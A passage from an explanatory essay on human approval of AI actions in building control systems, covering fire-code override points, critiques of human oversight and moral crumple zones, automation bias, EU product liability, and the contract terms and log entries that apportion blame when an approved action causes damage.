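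The panel must even be able to override devices that protect the equipment, such as the cut-out that stops a fan before its coil freezes. In everyday operation, that cut-out should take priority over the operator's commands. During a fire, a firefighter may reasonably accept a burst coil to keep smoke out of a staircase, but the building's operator has no authority to do so by approving an AI's proposal.

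Lifts and doors have similar rules. Under the North American lift code, smoke detectors or a key switch can recall the lifts to a set floor, and firefighters then use a key to run them from inside. The software that assigns lifts to passengers does not control them during this time. The International Building Code also requires many electrically locked exit doors to unlock when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. An approval gate can therefore control entry to a server room, but it must never delay anyone leaving.

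In England and Wales, the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 places the main duties on a "responsible person". In a workplace, this is the employer if the employer controls the premises. Buying an AI system doesn't transfer those duties to its supplier.

Installers should not give the AI write access to any of these points. Operator approval would be the wrong safeguard, because an operator could approve a command that the fire code doesn't allow them to give.

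### Does approval just move the blame?

Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is supposedly in charge. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have to approve both.

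A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* has met people who think they can stop worrying about an AI once somebody is overseeing it, the same attitude that worries Green.

Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not lower a system's classification, which answers part of Green's objection. The rest still applies, because a supplier can comply with the text of Article 14 without publishing how many errors its overseers catch. Green wrote about government decisions on matters such as bail and benefits, where errors may never be discovered. In a building, engineers can put hard limits on a supply-air setpoint and measure the result, so less depends on the reviewer. The objection applies most strongly to a supplier that offers an approval button instead of such limits.

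Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions were the major factor in making the accident serious, though it also blamed their training and the design of the control room. A building screen that shows the command instead of the valve's actual position could mislead an operator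 in the same way.

Approval logs make this kind of blame easy. Suppose the regional operator with 300 requests a day approves a proposal that turns off a pharmacy's cold room. The log contains the operator's name and the time, but probably not the name of the manager who decided one person could handle thirty buildings, or of the designer who made a cold room look like any other store on the screen.

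### The case for a named approver

Leaving out the approver's name would not make the outcome fairer, because the supplier could blame the building's sensors, the owner could blame the supplier, and the pharmacy would have nobody to call. Naming the approver also tells staff whom to warn beforehand, for instance if the cold room is full of vaccines that week.

Some evidence suggests that accountability makes people more careful. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer automation-bias errors than participants without that responsibility. The participants were students whose jobs were not at stake, but the result still suggests that an owner should hold approvers accountable for the quality of their decisions.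 Judging them by how fast they clear the queue would reward carelessness.

Whether it is fair to blame an approver depends on what they could have done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The first two depend largely on the employer. An operator should answer for approving the cold-room proposal if they could refuse it, saw "vaccines, 2 to 8 °C" on the request and had five minutes to think, but should not carry most of the blame if they saw "Store 4: cooling off" and had 24 seconds.

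Elish's argument is therefore a good reason for the owner to record who set the AI's limits and who decided how many requests each operator would receive, as well as who approved the action. The person who sets the number of requests may consider it more carefully if they know their name will be recorded.

### Who pays for the damage?

In most legal systems an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the pharmacy would normally claim for the spoiled vaccines against the building's owner or facilities company rather than the operator personally. The owner could then try to recover the money from the AI's supplier under their contract.

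The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help only some of the people harmed. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes damage to property used only for business, so the pharmacy couldn't claim for its stock, but a patient who fell ill after receiving a spoiled vaccine might have a claim.

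The operator's approval would not reduce the supplier's liability to that patient. If a defect and another person's mistake both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from whoever else was at fault. The directive also prevents manufacturers from excluding this liability by contract. These rules protect against the problem Elish describes, but only when someone is hurt or loses private property or data.

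The European Commission proposed a separate law on claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless owner therefore still depend on each country's law.

### What the contract and the log have to show

After the cold room warms up, the owner, the supplier and their insurers will ask much the same questions. The owner should settle most of the answers before the AI is switched on:

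| Question | What the contract should settle | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|
| Was the proposal wrong? | What the supplier promises, and for which rooms | The readings behind the proposal |
| Could the operator have caught it? | The most requests one person may receive in an hour | What the screen displayed, how long it was open and how many requests were waiting |
| Who let the AI control this room? | Who may set or widen its limits | The name and date for each change |
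| Had the AI changed since the owner tested it? | Notice and a new test before each update | The version in use |
| Did the equipment obey? | Who is responsible for the link between the AI and the controls | The actual state of the equipment afterwards |

These entries are in addition to the old value, new value and reason that an operator needs to reverse an action. The entry in the second row protects the operator most, but a supplier is least likely to offer it without being asked.

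Owners should be wary of a clause that makes the customer responsible for every action its staff approve. That may be fair for ten well-explained requests a week, but with 300 a day, the supplier would be using the operator's approval to avoid paying for its own mistakes. A better clause would divide the loss by cause, so that the supplier pays for a faulty calculation and the owner pays for ignoring a clear warning.

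The owner also has to keep the log long enough to cover a later legal claim. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An owner who deletes everything after six months could lose the only evidence that the operator had 24 seconds to decide. The contract should also guarantee access to the records if the supplier goes out of business or the owner switches products.
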